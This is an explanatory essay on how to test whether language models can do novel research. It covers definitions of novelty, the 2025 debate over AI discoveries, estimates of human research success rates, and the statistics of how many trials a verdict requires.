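# Testing whether a language model can do novel research: experimental design, human success rates and the number of trials

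## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. By itself, a model only takes in and produces text. For longer tasks, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as web search or code execution, stores its notes, and returns the result of each step so that the model can choose the next one. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

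People have argued since at least 2023 about whether language models can do novel research, and a good part of the argument is about experimental design. Two people can disagree about the same model because they differ on whether one lucky success is enough or the model must produce results consistently, or on whether an expert may guide it.

### What makes research novel

Research is novel when its result is new to the world, correct, and of interest to a field. A result can have two of these properties and lack the third, as an example from number theory shows. Some prime numbers, such as 5, 13 and 17, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every one of them is the sum of two squares (13 is 4 plus 9). Suppose a model picks a sixty-digit prime of this kind at random and finds its two squares. The sum is almost certainly new, and a few lines of code can check it, but it would not interest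 number theorists. Suppose instead that the model proves the general rule. The proof is correct and the rule matters, but Leonhard Euler proved it in the eighteenth century. Finally, suppose the model announces a simple formula for the next such prime. The formula is new and would be of great interest if it were correct, but it fails on the twentieth case.

Showing that a result is new is difficult because a literature search cannot prove that no earlier source exists. A result can also be new even if the techniques behind it are not. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released hundreds of solutions to open mathematical problems. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a favorite trick from his own papers in two of them. He still called the solutions deeply creative, and said that, according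 to common wisdom, human mathematicians also rely on skillfully reusing a few tricks.

Correctness is harder to establish in some fields than in others. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. A chemist has to run experiments, which take time and money, so a model that proposes hundreds of ideas can easily exceed what a laboratory can test.

Interest is the least precisely defined of the conditions. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that correct new findings are easy to produce, because anyone can derive another fact by chaining together a few known ones. Findings that a research community considers important are harder to produce, and according to the commentary, what counts as important is more arbitrary than researchers like to admit, since it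 depends partly on taste and fashion. One partial remedy is to use questions that people asked before any model tried them, so that their interest is on record and nobody has to judge it after seeing who found the answer.

The RAND commentary also describes a stricter standard, which requires a new concept that makes a human reader say "I get it now" and build on it. Darwin's natural selection meets that standard. A long calculation that yields a correct answer but no insight may well be novel research without meeting it.

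### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Language models can do novel research" can mean several things. The existence claim is that a model has produced at least one new and correct result. The rate claim is that a model succeeds in a stated share of attempts, usually compared with people. Opponents of both claims often hold that a model cannot do novel research under any reasonable conditions, which is the inability claim.

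One verified result establishes the existence claim, however many attempts fail before or after it. A rate claim also requires the number of attempts. If a model succeeds *k* times in *n* attempts, the estimated rate is *k*/*n*, but a list of successes gives only *k*. For example, a company that reports ten discoveries may have made twenty attempts or two million.

A complete count with no successes is not enough to establish the inability claim. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred will fail twenty times in a row about 82 percent of the time. Twenty failures with one prompt are also poor evidence about a different prompt, a better scaffold or a month of coaching. Evidence for inability therefore has to come from many attempts under many conditions, and it applies only to the models tested, which developers replace within months.

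A success counts against the claim that language models cannot do novel research, but it may be luck. A program that prints random words will eventually print an insight, and nobody would say that it can do research. Someone who believes models lack the ability can therefore dismiss an isolated success, but they are then arguing about how often models succeed, not whether they can.

### The dispute of 2025

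Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, wrote on the online forum LessWrong that language models had never done anything important. He argued that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and, despite all they had memorized, had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, quoted the passage on the same forum and asked for counterexamples. In the passage Wyeth denied the existence claim, but Demski reported that his underlying view was the inability claim: models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do novel research.

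Demski offered one case, which he called a rumor. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model gave a plausible causal explanation of the failure and suggested a modified setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up somewhere, but a further search using the details of the suggestion found nobody discussing it. Demski tentatively concluded that the number of insights was above zero. The story is thin evidence because it comes without a name or a transcript, and nobody knows how many other chemists received suggestions that failed. But it has the elements an existence claim needs: a stated problem, a proposal, an experimental check and a search for earlier sources.

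Demski also had a theoretical reason to think such insights were possible. He cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use this fact to answer other questions, although it had to piece the fact together from scattered numbers. Demski granted that the setup was artificial, since people already knew the answer. He wanted to find out whether models assemble knowledge that nobody has.

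Participants in the thread proposed other candidates. One was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search kept the promising ones. A few of the programs built a cap set (a collection of points of which no three lie on a line) with 512 points in eight dimensions, a problem that had already interested some mathematicians. A critic replied that the model had only written code as part of a larger system. That objection is fair only if the claim is about the model alone, rather than the model with its scaffold. Another candidate was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who credited language models with an interesting conjecture and with a more elegant proof of it than their own. However, the three researchers had proved the conjecture first, and they had picked the elegant proof from among many wrong ones.

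One respondent thought it obvious that models had produced some insights somewhere in the world, and that the important question was whether anyone could get a model to generate and recognize genuine insights on its own, at least as often as human scientists do. Demski answered that this was a different position from "it has never happened", which was the one he had set out to test. He was right, but the respondent's question is a better guide for an experimenter, partly because it requires the model to recognize its own insights. If a model produces ten proofs and a mathematician finds the one that holds, the mathematician has done some of the research.

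Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, raised a similar puzzle in his essay *Questions about the Future of AI* (April 21, 2025). Models have memorized practically every known fact, he wrote, and even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would keep noticing pairs of facts that together imply a third. He asked why models had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. He had first put this question to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than a year earlier. In February 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to an earlier wording of it in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen recalled quipping in 2023 that models probably had made discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 he found that less clear.

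Patel's essay includes a reply from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought that nobody notices a connection until both ideas are in attention at the same time, and that there are far too many pairs of ideas for any person or machine to go through quickly. Patel accepted the point about pairs but observed that people had found plenty of such connections with much less knowledge than a model has. Another correspondent doubted that easy discoveries remained in existing text. Patel replied that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of facts, so humans could hardly have used them up. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how many of those pairs are worth anything, and a searcher has to examine the worthless ones too. Patel also compares models with a moderately intelligent person who has a model's memory,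 but no such person exists, so nobody can measure how often that person would make a discovery.

By the autumn of 2025, reports of proofs by language models had become common, and Wyeth listed his reasons for discounting them. Sometimes the model had only written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound. Sometimes an expert had exchanged so many messages with it that nobody could tell which of them had directed the proof. In other cases the result was not new, or humans immediately improved on it or proved it independently, or nobody seemed to care about it. Most of these are proper tests of novelty, interest and outside help. The objection to enumerating cases is too broad, because it would also exclude the proof of the four-color theorem, which human mathematicians completed in 1976 by having a computer check a long list of configurations. The objection about later improvements is also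 flawed, because a result can be new when it appears even if somebody improves it the following week.

Mathematical results from 2026 settled the existence claim. Wyeth had agreed in Demski's thread that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a widely used proof checker and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

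### Terms for the questions that remain

It is still unknown how often language models succeed at novel research, in which fields, with how much help, and compared with whom. Each of these questions requires defining some terms.

A *trial* is one complete attempt at a research task, by one model or one person, under fixed conditions. For example, a model might get one open problem, one prompt and three hours of computing. The *denominator* is the number of all trials, including the failures that often go unreported. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is a useful example because part of the denominator is public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3 percent. OpenAI described only 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 6 percent.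 If the model attempted some problems more than once, there were more trials than problems, and the success rate per trial was lower.

The *base rate* is the share of comparable human attempts that succeed. If ten doctoral students each spend a year on open problems of a certain kind and two of them solve one, the base rate is 20 percent. A model that solves 9 percent of the same problems would look mediocre against that rate, but very impressive if the base rate were one in a thousand.

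*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, coaching or training. It ranges from typing a single question into a chat window to building a scaffold, supplying worked examples and trying fifty prompts. Cowen's quip was in effect a guess that elicitation had been poor.

*Guidance* is the help a supervisor gives during a project, from choosing the question to correcting errors. According to *Quanta Magazine*, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Coaching can count as both guidance and elicitation. A failure is better evidence of inability if the testers worked hard on elicitation, but a success after heavy guidance is weaker evidence that the model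 did the research.

*Contamination* is the presence of the answer, or of strong hints at it, in a model's training data or inputs. Demski's thread contains an early example. Google's AI co-scientist, a research system based on language models, had produced five hypotheses for a team of biologists, and one of them matched a finding that the team had verified but not yet published. One participant then found an article reporting that the team had already published a related finding and had given it to the system. Another was suspicious because there were five hypotheses, and a tester who already knows the answer will probably read it into one of several suggestions. The reply was that this depends on the problem, since a handful of guesses is unlikely to include a solution that is hard to find and easy to check.

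## How often human researchers succeed

Nobody keeps a register of all research attempts, so the human success rate can only be estimated from partial records. Universities record how many students begin and finish a doctorate, bibliographic databases list who has published, and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. These records cover different people and different kinds of success, and they yield rates from 72 percent to less than 1 percent.

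### Doctorates and the years after them

Doctoral programs come closest to a controlled test, because a student has to produce original research to graduate and the university has a record of everyone who started. In the United States, 56.6 percent of doctoral students who entered between 1992 and 1995 finished within ten years, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *The Crucial Issue of Doctoral Non-completion*. The rate was 63.6 percent in engineering, 54.7 percent in mathematics and the physical sciences, and 49.3 percent in the humanities. Statistics Canada's *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025) gives a ten-year completion rate of 72 percent for students who entered in the 2011/2012 academic year (79 percent in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 66 percent in other fields).

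The result depends heavily on the time allowed. In the American cohorts, 5 percent of students had finished after three years, 23 percent after five and 46 percent after seven, according to a year-by-year breakdown by the Council of Graduate Schools. A tester who measured completion only at three years would have concluded that hardly anyone can complete a doctorate. People who received a US doctorate in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in the program and 7.3 years in graduate school overall, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

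A completion rate of 57 or 72 percent does not measure the chance that a doctoral student solves a given problem. An admissions committee selected the students, a supervisor advised them for years, and they could usually change the question if the original proved too hard. On the other hand, some students leave because they run out of money or find a better job rather than because their research has failed.

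Publication is the best available measure for the years after the doctorate. It is a weak sign of novelty, since journals accept many minor results and a co-author may have contributed little, but databases record it for very large numbers of people. Chen, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation*, matched 347,838 people who completed UK doctorates between 2000 and 2020 to their publications and found at least one publication for 61 percent. The share who published during the doctorate rose from about 37 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2020. Over the same period, universities pushed students harder to publish and the databases added journals, so the rise probably overstates any improvement in students' ability.

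The share who published anything from the second year after the thesis onward stayed at about 45 to 50 percent. It was 56.4 percent in medicine, 42.6 percent in engineering and 20.6 percent in the arts and humanities, where journal articles matter less.

*Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* (Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues, 2016) covers five fields from 1951 to 2010. The researchers restricted the sample to people with rare names to attribute papers correctly. In economics, 25 percent of doctorate holders had published at least one article, compared with 69 percent in astrophysics. Among those who published, about 40 percent in astrophysics and genetics kept publishing for more than twenty years, compared with about 20 percent in chemistry and between 5 and 20 percent in economics.

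Multiplying these rates by the American completion rates gives a rough estimate of how many doctoral students reach each stage of a research career. Of 100 people who begin a doctorate in astrophysics, about 55 finish, 38 publish at least once and 15 go on publishing for more than twenty years. In economics, between one and three publish for that long. The rates come from different cohorts, and Waaijer and colleagues ignored papers published after a gap of more than five years, which makes careers look shorter in a field where people publish slowly.

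Many scientists in other countries also stop publishing early. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000. About a third stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. Stopping does not necessarily mean that a researcher failed, however. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications 'more important for career than PhD success'* describes a study in which 41 percent of postdoctoral researchers left academia. The study attributed this to a bottleneck unrelated to the qualifications of those who left. But researchers who wrote their first highly cited paper as postdocs were 7 percentage points more likely to stay than those who had none.

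### A small group writes most of the papers

Output is also very uneven among people who publish. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916 and the contributions of physicists in a historical handbook. According to *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977), he found that the number of people with *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one, and that about 60 percent of authors have only one. The second figure follows from the first. If *A* authors have one paper, then *A*/4 have two, *A*/9 have three and so on, so the total number of authors is *A*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *A*π²/6, or about 1.64*A*. Authors with a single paper are therefore 1/1.64 of the total, or 61 percent.

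The same rule implies that the 6 percent of authors who write ten or more papers produce about 45 percent of the total, if nobody writes more than 100.

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found an even smaller core in modern data. Of the 15.2 million authors in the Scopus database from 1996 to 2011, fewer than 1 percent published in every one of the 16 years. Members of this group wrote or co-wrote 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations. Outside the core, the mean number of papers per author was 4.9 and the median was one. A model with three comparable papers would therefore fall below the mean for authors outside the core but above the median.

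Waaijer and colleagues point out that the database also includes technicians and undergraduates, and that one year without a paper excludes an author from the core, so the 1 percent is not the success rate of trained researchers. The figure for highly cited papers also needs careful interpretation, because the head of a laboratory is often an author of papers that other people mostly conceived and wrote.

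Unequal output need not reflect unequal ability either. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed a theory of cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely. A researcher with a well-known paper finds it easier to get grants, students and collaborators, so large differences in output could arise among people who started out equally able. Lotka's inverse-square law is a limiting case of the distribution Price's theory predicts.

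Differences in performance between scientists last. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) reports that among 320,564 scientists with at least 25 years of publishing experience, only a tiny number of low early performers ever reached the top. We would expect this if ability were stable, but also if early advantages accumulated, and the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

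### Luck and ability within a career

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied when in their careers scientists produce their best work. They took 2,887 physicists whose publication records spanned at least 20 years and measured each paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication. Only 5 percent wrote a paper with 200 or more citations. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they write each year accounts for this.

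If a physicist writes 50 papers, the chance that the best is among the first five is therefore only 10 percent. A handful of attempts is weak evidence of how good a researcher's best work will be.

The researchers then tried to separate luck from ability. They first tested a model in which everyone draws the impact of each paper from the same distribution, so that people differ only in how many papers they write. It got the random timing right but did not fit the differences between people: physicists with a very highly cited paper also tended to have high citation counts for their other papers. They therefore proposed the Q model:

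*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, and *p* is the potential of the project, which every researcher draws at random from the same distribution. *Q* is specific to each researcher and stays roughly constant over a career. The logarithms of *p* and *Q* both follow a bell curve, with estimated variances of 0.93 and 0.21. Luck in the choice of project therefore accounts for about 82 percent of the variance in the logarithm of citations, and differences between researchers account for the remaining 18 percent.

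Ability still matters, because *Q* multiplies the citations of every paper a person writes. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a *Q* of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best one can be expected to reach 30 citations. If a physicist with a *Q* of 10 writes the same number, the best one can be expected to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

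The published estimates imply that the physicist with a *Q* of 10 would need to write about 120 papers for one to reach 250 citations, and the physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 would need more than 400,000. This assumes that the bell curve still holds that far into its tail.

The main sample of 2,887 physicists excludes people who left after a few papers, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge. It's also unclear whether *Q* measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an old model, in which scientists copy many of their citations from other papers' reference lists, can be modified to produce the same pattern. If that model is right, a researcher with many highly cited papers has them partly because citations attract more citations.

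*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts the Q model's account of differences between people but finds that it doesn't fully explain changes within a career, since people go through periods in which their work has more impact than usual. These objections don't undermine the case for judging researchers on many attempts, but the exact split between luck and ability may be wrong.

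### Open problems before AI took part

Lists of open problems avoid the trouble with citations, since each question is already on record as interesting and it is usually clear whether somebody has answered it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* compiles the history of solutions for several such lists. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had AI agents gather the data and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

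The most useful list for estimating a base rate is the mathematician Ben Green's collection of problems in number theory, combinatorics and related fields, which he has circulated since 2018. METR counts 101 items, of which mathematicians resolved 13 from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. That is about 2 percent of the list each year. The Open Problems Project, a collection of 78 problems in computational geometry, has 17 resolutions, none of which METR attributes to AI. Thirteen came by 2010 and the other four in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. METR doesn't give an annual rate for this list because it doesn't have the dates when problems were added.

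More famous problems take longer to solve. In 1998, the mathematician Stephen Smale published 18 problems for the next century. By METR's count, people had resolved four of them before an AI-assisted result in 2026 added a fifth. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Both lists are too short to give a precise success rate.

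Green's 2 percent is a rate per problem per year for the whole profession, and nobody knows how many attempts went into it. If ten mathematicians make a serious attempt at every problem each year, the success rate per attempt is about 0.2 percent. If only one problem in five gets a serious attempt each year, from one person, the rate is about 10 percent.

For the same reason, the 2 percent is not directly comparable with the 9.3 percent of problems that OpenAI reported solving in October 2026. Those problems were different and may have been easier, and the human figure covers a year of scattered effort in which many problems may have had no one working on them.

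### Choosing the comparison group and the unit

The meaning of "better than people" depends on which people the tester compares the model with. Most adults never try to do research. US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, about one for every 4,600 adults in the country, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. First-year doctoral students are a much stronger group. If 57 to 72 percent finish and about half of those publish later, roughly one in three will publish research after the doctorate. Professors have also passed the selection that comes after the doctorate.

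The best specialist is the hardest comparison, and it's easy to get wrong. A fair test has to name the specialists before anyone knows who will solve the problem. Someone who asks whether a model can match Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem solved by 2025, has picked him after seeing the result, and people chosen because they succeeded have a success rate of 100 percent.

The unit matters just as much. In an invented example, several groups of researchers and a model work on the same 100 open problems. A human attempt takes three months, or 500 working hours, and a model's attempt takes five hours and costs $100. A working year is 2,000 hours and costs $60,000 for a student, $200,000 for a professor and $300,000 for a leading specialist.

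| Group | Attempts | Problems solved | Solved per attempt | Solved per working year | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults chosen at random | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | none solved |
| First-year doctoral students | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.02 | $3,000,000 |
| Professors in the field | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.08 | $2,500,000 |
| Leading specialists | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.4 | $750,000 |
| Model | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 2 | $20,000 |

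In this table, the model does no better per attempt than a first-year student and succeeds one twentieth as often as a specialist. But it solves five times as many problems as a specialist per working year, and almost forty times as many per dollar.

The table excludes the cost of checking. Only five of the model's 1,000 proposed solutions are correct, and someone has to find them. If a professor paid $100 an hour spends five hours checking each proposed solution, the cost per correct solution rises from $20,000 to $120,000. At 40 hours each, it rises to $820,000, which is more than the specialists cost. Human researchers create less checking work for others because they discard most of their own failed attempts. If a program can check the model's proofs, checking costs almost nothing, so whether the model is worth the money can depend on the field.

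The right unit depends on the question. A laboratory deciding whether to buy access to a model should look at the cost per verified result, including the cost of checking. Success per attempt is a better measure of how well the model chooses and carries out a line of research, provided the attempts are of similar length.

### Whether a model without discoveries is like most people

Patel asked why models that had memorized so much had discovered nothing. One possible reply is that most people never discover anything either, and nobody concludes from this that they can't think.

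The reply is sound against anyone who treats a lack of discoveries as proof that a system cannot reason. Chen and colleagues found no publications for 39 percent of the UK doctorate holders, all of whom had written a thesis, although their matching will have missed some publications. The reply also applies to a tester who gives a model 20 short attempts at problems from Green's list and reports that it solved none, because most professional mathematicians would probably have solved none either.

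The reply is a poor defense, however, of a model that has failed a large and fair test. Most people have never worked on an open problem, so their lack of successes is no evidence about their ability. But a model with no successes in 10,000 serious attempts has a measured success rate close to zero on those problems.

People and models also differ in training. Researchers have gone through years of selection and instruction, so an untrained adult's record is weak evidence of what that adult could do after the same preparation. Doctoral students may have no results when they start, but more than half eventually complete an original thesis. A model has already read far more than any of them, so its failures are harder to blame on a lack of knowledge. They may still come from a lack of practice in doing research, which a tester can check by giving the model that practice.

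The last difference is that a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Even a very low success rate might then produce a steady supply of discoveries, in which case finding none would be surprising. But the copies vary less than human researchers do. The estimates of Sinatra and colleagues imply that the best of 1,000 papers by 1,000 different physicists would get about 1.4 times as many citations as the best of 1,000 by a single average physicist.

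Low ability is also less of a barrier when many more attempts are possible. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 would need to write 400,000 papers to have one great success, which is practically impossible. If a model had the same *Q*, its owner could pay for 400,000 attempts, but would still need a way to recognize the good one.

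## How many trials a verdict needs

A model that cannot do research and one that rarely succeeds at it will both usually fail a test of only a few trials. How well a tester can tell them apart depends mainly on the number of trials.

### When every trial fails

If a model succeeds in 10 percent of trials, it has a 90 percent chance of failing one trial, an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of failing two in a row, and a 0.9ⁿ chance of failing *n* in a row. In general, a model with a success rate of *p* fails all *n* trials with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of success in another.

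After *n* failures, the tester wants to know which success rates are still plausible. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails both of two trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 78 percent, so the test can't rule out that it succeeds three times in four. If it fails all of 15 trials, the bound falls to 18 percent.

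*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical studies and uses it to plan them. Up to 31 percent of patients permanently lose some hearing after initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin. If seven patients take a protective treatment along with the drug and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 percent. For 95 percent confidence, they need nine patients.

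When all *n* trials fail and *n* is more than about 30, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls this shortcut the rule of three. After a hundred straight failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose they succeed at a certain kind of problem 5 percent of the time, a rate well within the range that records of human research allow. The probability that 15 human attempts would all fail is then 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent, so a model that fails 15 times has done no worse than almost half of such groups of attempts. A tester needs 59 straight failures to reject a success rate of 5 percent, 299 to reject 1 percent, and 2,995 to reject 0.1 percent.

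The bound is only an upper limit, so after 15 failures the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 18 percent. It also holds only if the graders would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for an event before trusting a report that it never happened, and this advice also applies to research results that are hard to check. If graders recognize only half of the correct results, the bound doubles, and the true rate could be as high as 36 percent after 15 apparent failures.

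A single success also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If a model succeeds once in 15 trials, the standard exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.2 to 32 percent.

### Comparing a model with people

A comparison needs far more trials, because chance affects both groups. The tester has to choose two error rates in advance. The first is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, which is usually 5 percent. The second is the chance of missing a real difference, usually 20 percent, in which case the experiment has a power of 80 percent. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of trials needed in each group is

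*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two error rates. The expressions under the square roots measure how much the results vary by chance.

When the two rates are 5 percent and 10 percent, the first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.13875, or 0.730, and the second is 0.84 × √0.1375, or 0.311. The square of their sum is about 1.085, and dividing that by 0.05² gives 434 trials per group, or 435 with unrounded constants. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same rates for repeat operations on broken ankles and gets 433 because of rounding.

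| True success rates | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 49 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,158 |

In three of these rows, one group succeeds twice as often as the other. The number of trials needed varies more than tenfold across them, but the expected number of successes in both groups combined stays between 60 and 70. Failures carry little information when nearly every trial fails, so the tester has to keep going until enough successes have accumulated.

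The number of trials needed depends even more on the size of the difference. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, halving the expected effect quadruples the sample needed to compare two averages. This is approximately true for success rates too. Distinguishing a 5 percent success rate from 7.5 percent takes 1,471 trials per group, 3.4 times as many as distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent.

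Running 435 trials may be practical for a model, but if each human attempt takes three months, 435 attempts would take 109 years of work. Comparing the model with a known human success rate would avoid this, but few reliable rates exist for comparable problems. The alternative is to test only for large differences. About 50 attempts per group are enough to detect the difference between a 25 percent success rate for the model and a 5 percent rate for people.

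### Repeated runs on the same problems

Running a model repeatedly on the same problems provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials, because the outcomes are correlated. For example, a model will fail an impossible problem every time, so nine failures on it don't count as nine independent tests.

Statisticians measure how similar the outcomes of runs on the same problem are with the intraclass correlation, *ρ* (rho), which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between problems. If *ρ* is 0, repeating a problem gives as much information as trying a new one. If it is 1, all runs on a problem have the same outcome. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of runs overall and *ρ* is 0.5. After solving a problem in one run, it has a 52.5 percent chance of solving it in another.

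For *m* runs on each problem, Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the design effect as

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of runs by *D* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give as much information. Veterinary researchers use the formula because cows in the same herd tend to catch the same diseases.

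Suppose a tester gives a model 15 problems nine times each, for a total of 135 runs, the same as the number of submissions in one benchmark of open research questions. With *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so the 135 runs are equivalent to 27 independent runs. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10 percent, rather than the 2 percent that 135 independent failures would give. More runs on the same 15 problems would hardly help, since even a million per problem would be equivalent to only 30 independent runs.

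The value of 0.5 is realistic for question-answering agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on two benchmarks, one of general tasks that require tools and one of questions that require several documents. They mostly ran agents 64 times on each question. Open research problems may well differ, and a tester whose runs all fail can't estimate *ρ* from them because the results don't vary. Even when some runs succeed, the estimate takes many repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

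Ignoring the correlation between related questions makes results look more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, was three times as large once he accounted for this grouping, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. More recently, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

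It is therefore best to spread a fixed number of runs over as many different problems as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 runs on each of 10. This advice is hard to follow in research, since every additional problem has to be open, interesting and possible to grade.

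Repeats are still worthwhile up to a point, because a single run is a poor guide to what a model can do with a problem. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks that required them to find and operate a published specialist model. They varied conditions such as the agent's information, time and model, and ran each configuration five times. In 42 percent of configurations, only some of the runs finished the task. They concluded that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs each.

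Testers cannot remove this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks and found that results varied even at a temperature of zero. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one agent wrote that it would search for a piece of code and the other that it would check the source code. The first searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

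Repeated runs are also the right choice if the tester only cares about these 15 problems, for example because a laboratory needs them solved. The design effect applies when the tester wants to generalize to other problems of the same kind.

### Success within several tries

Benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If a model has attempted a task *m* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that include a success:

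pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20 percent. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 78 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single try. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five tries, but only 15.5 percent all five times. These results show that the tasks varied widely in difficulty. If the agent had had the same 34.4 percent chance on every task, it would have solved 88 percent at least once and 0.5 percent all five times.

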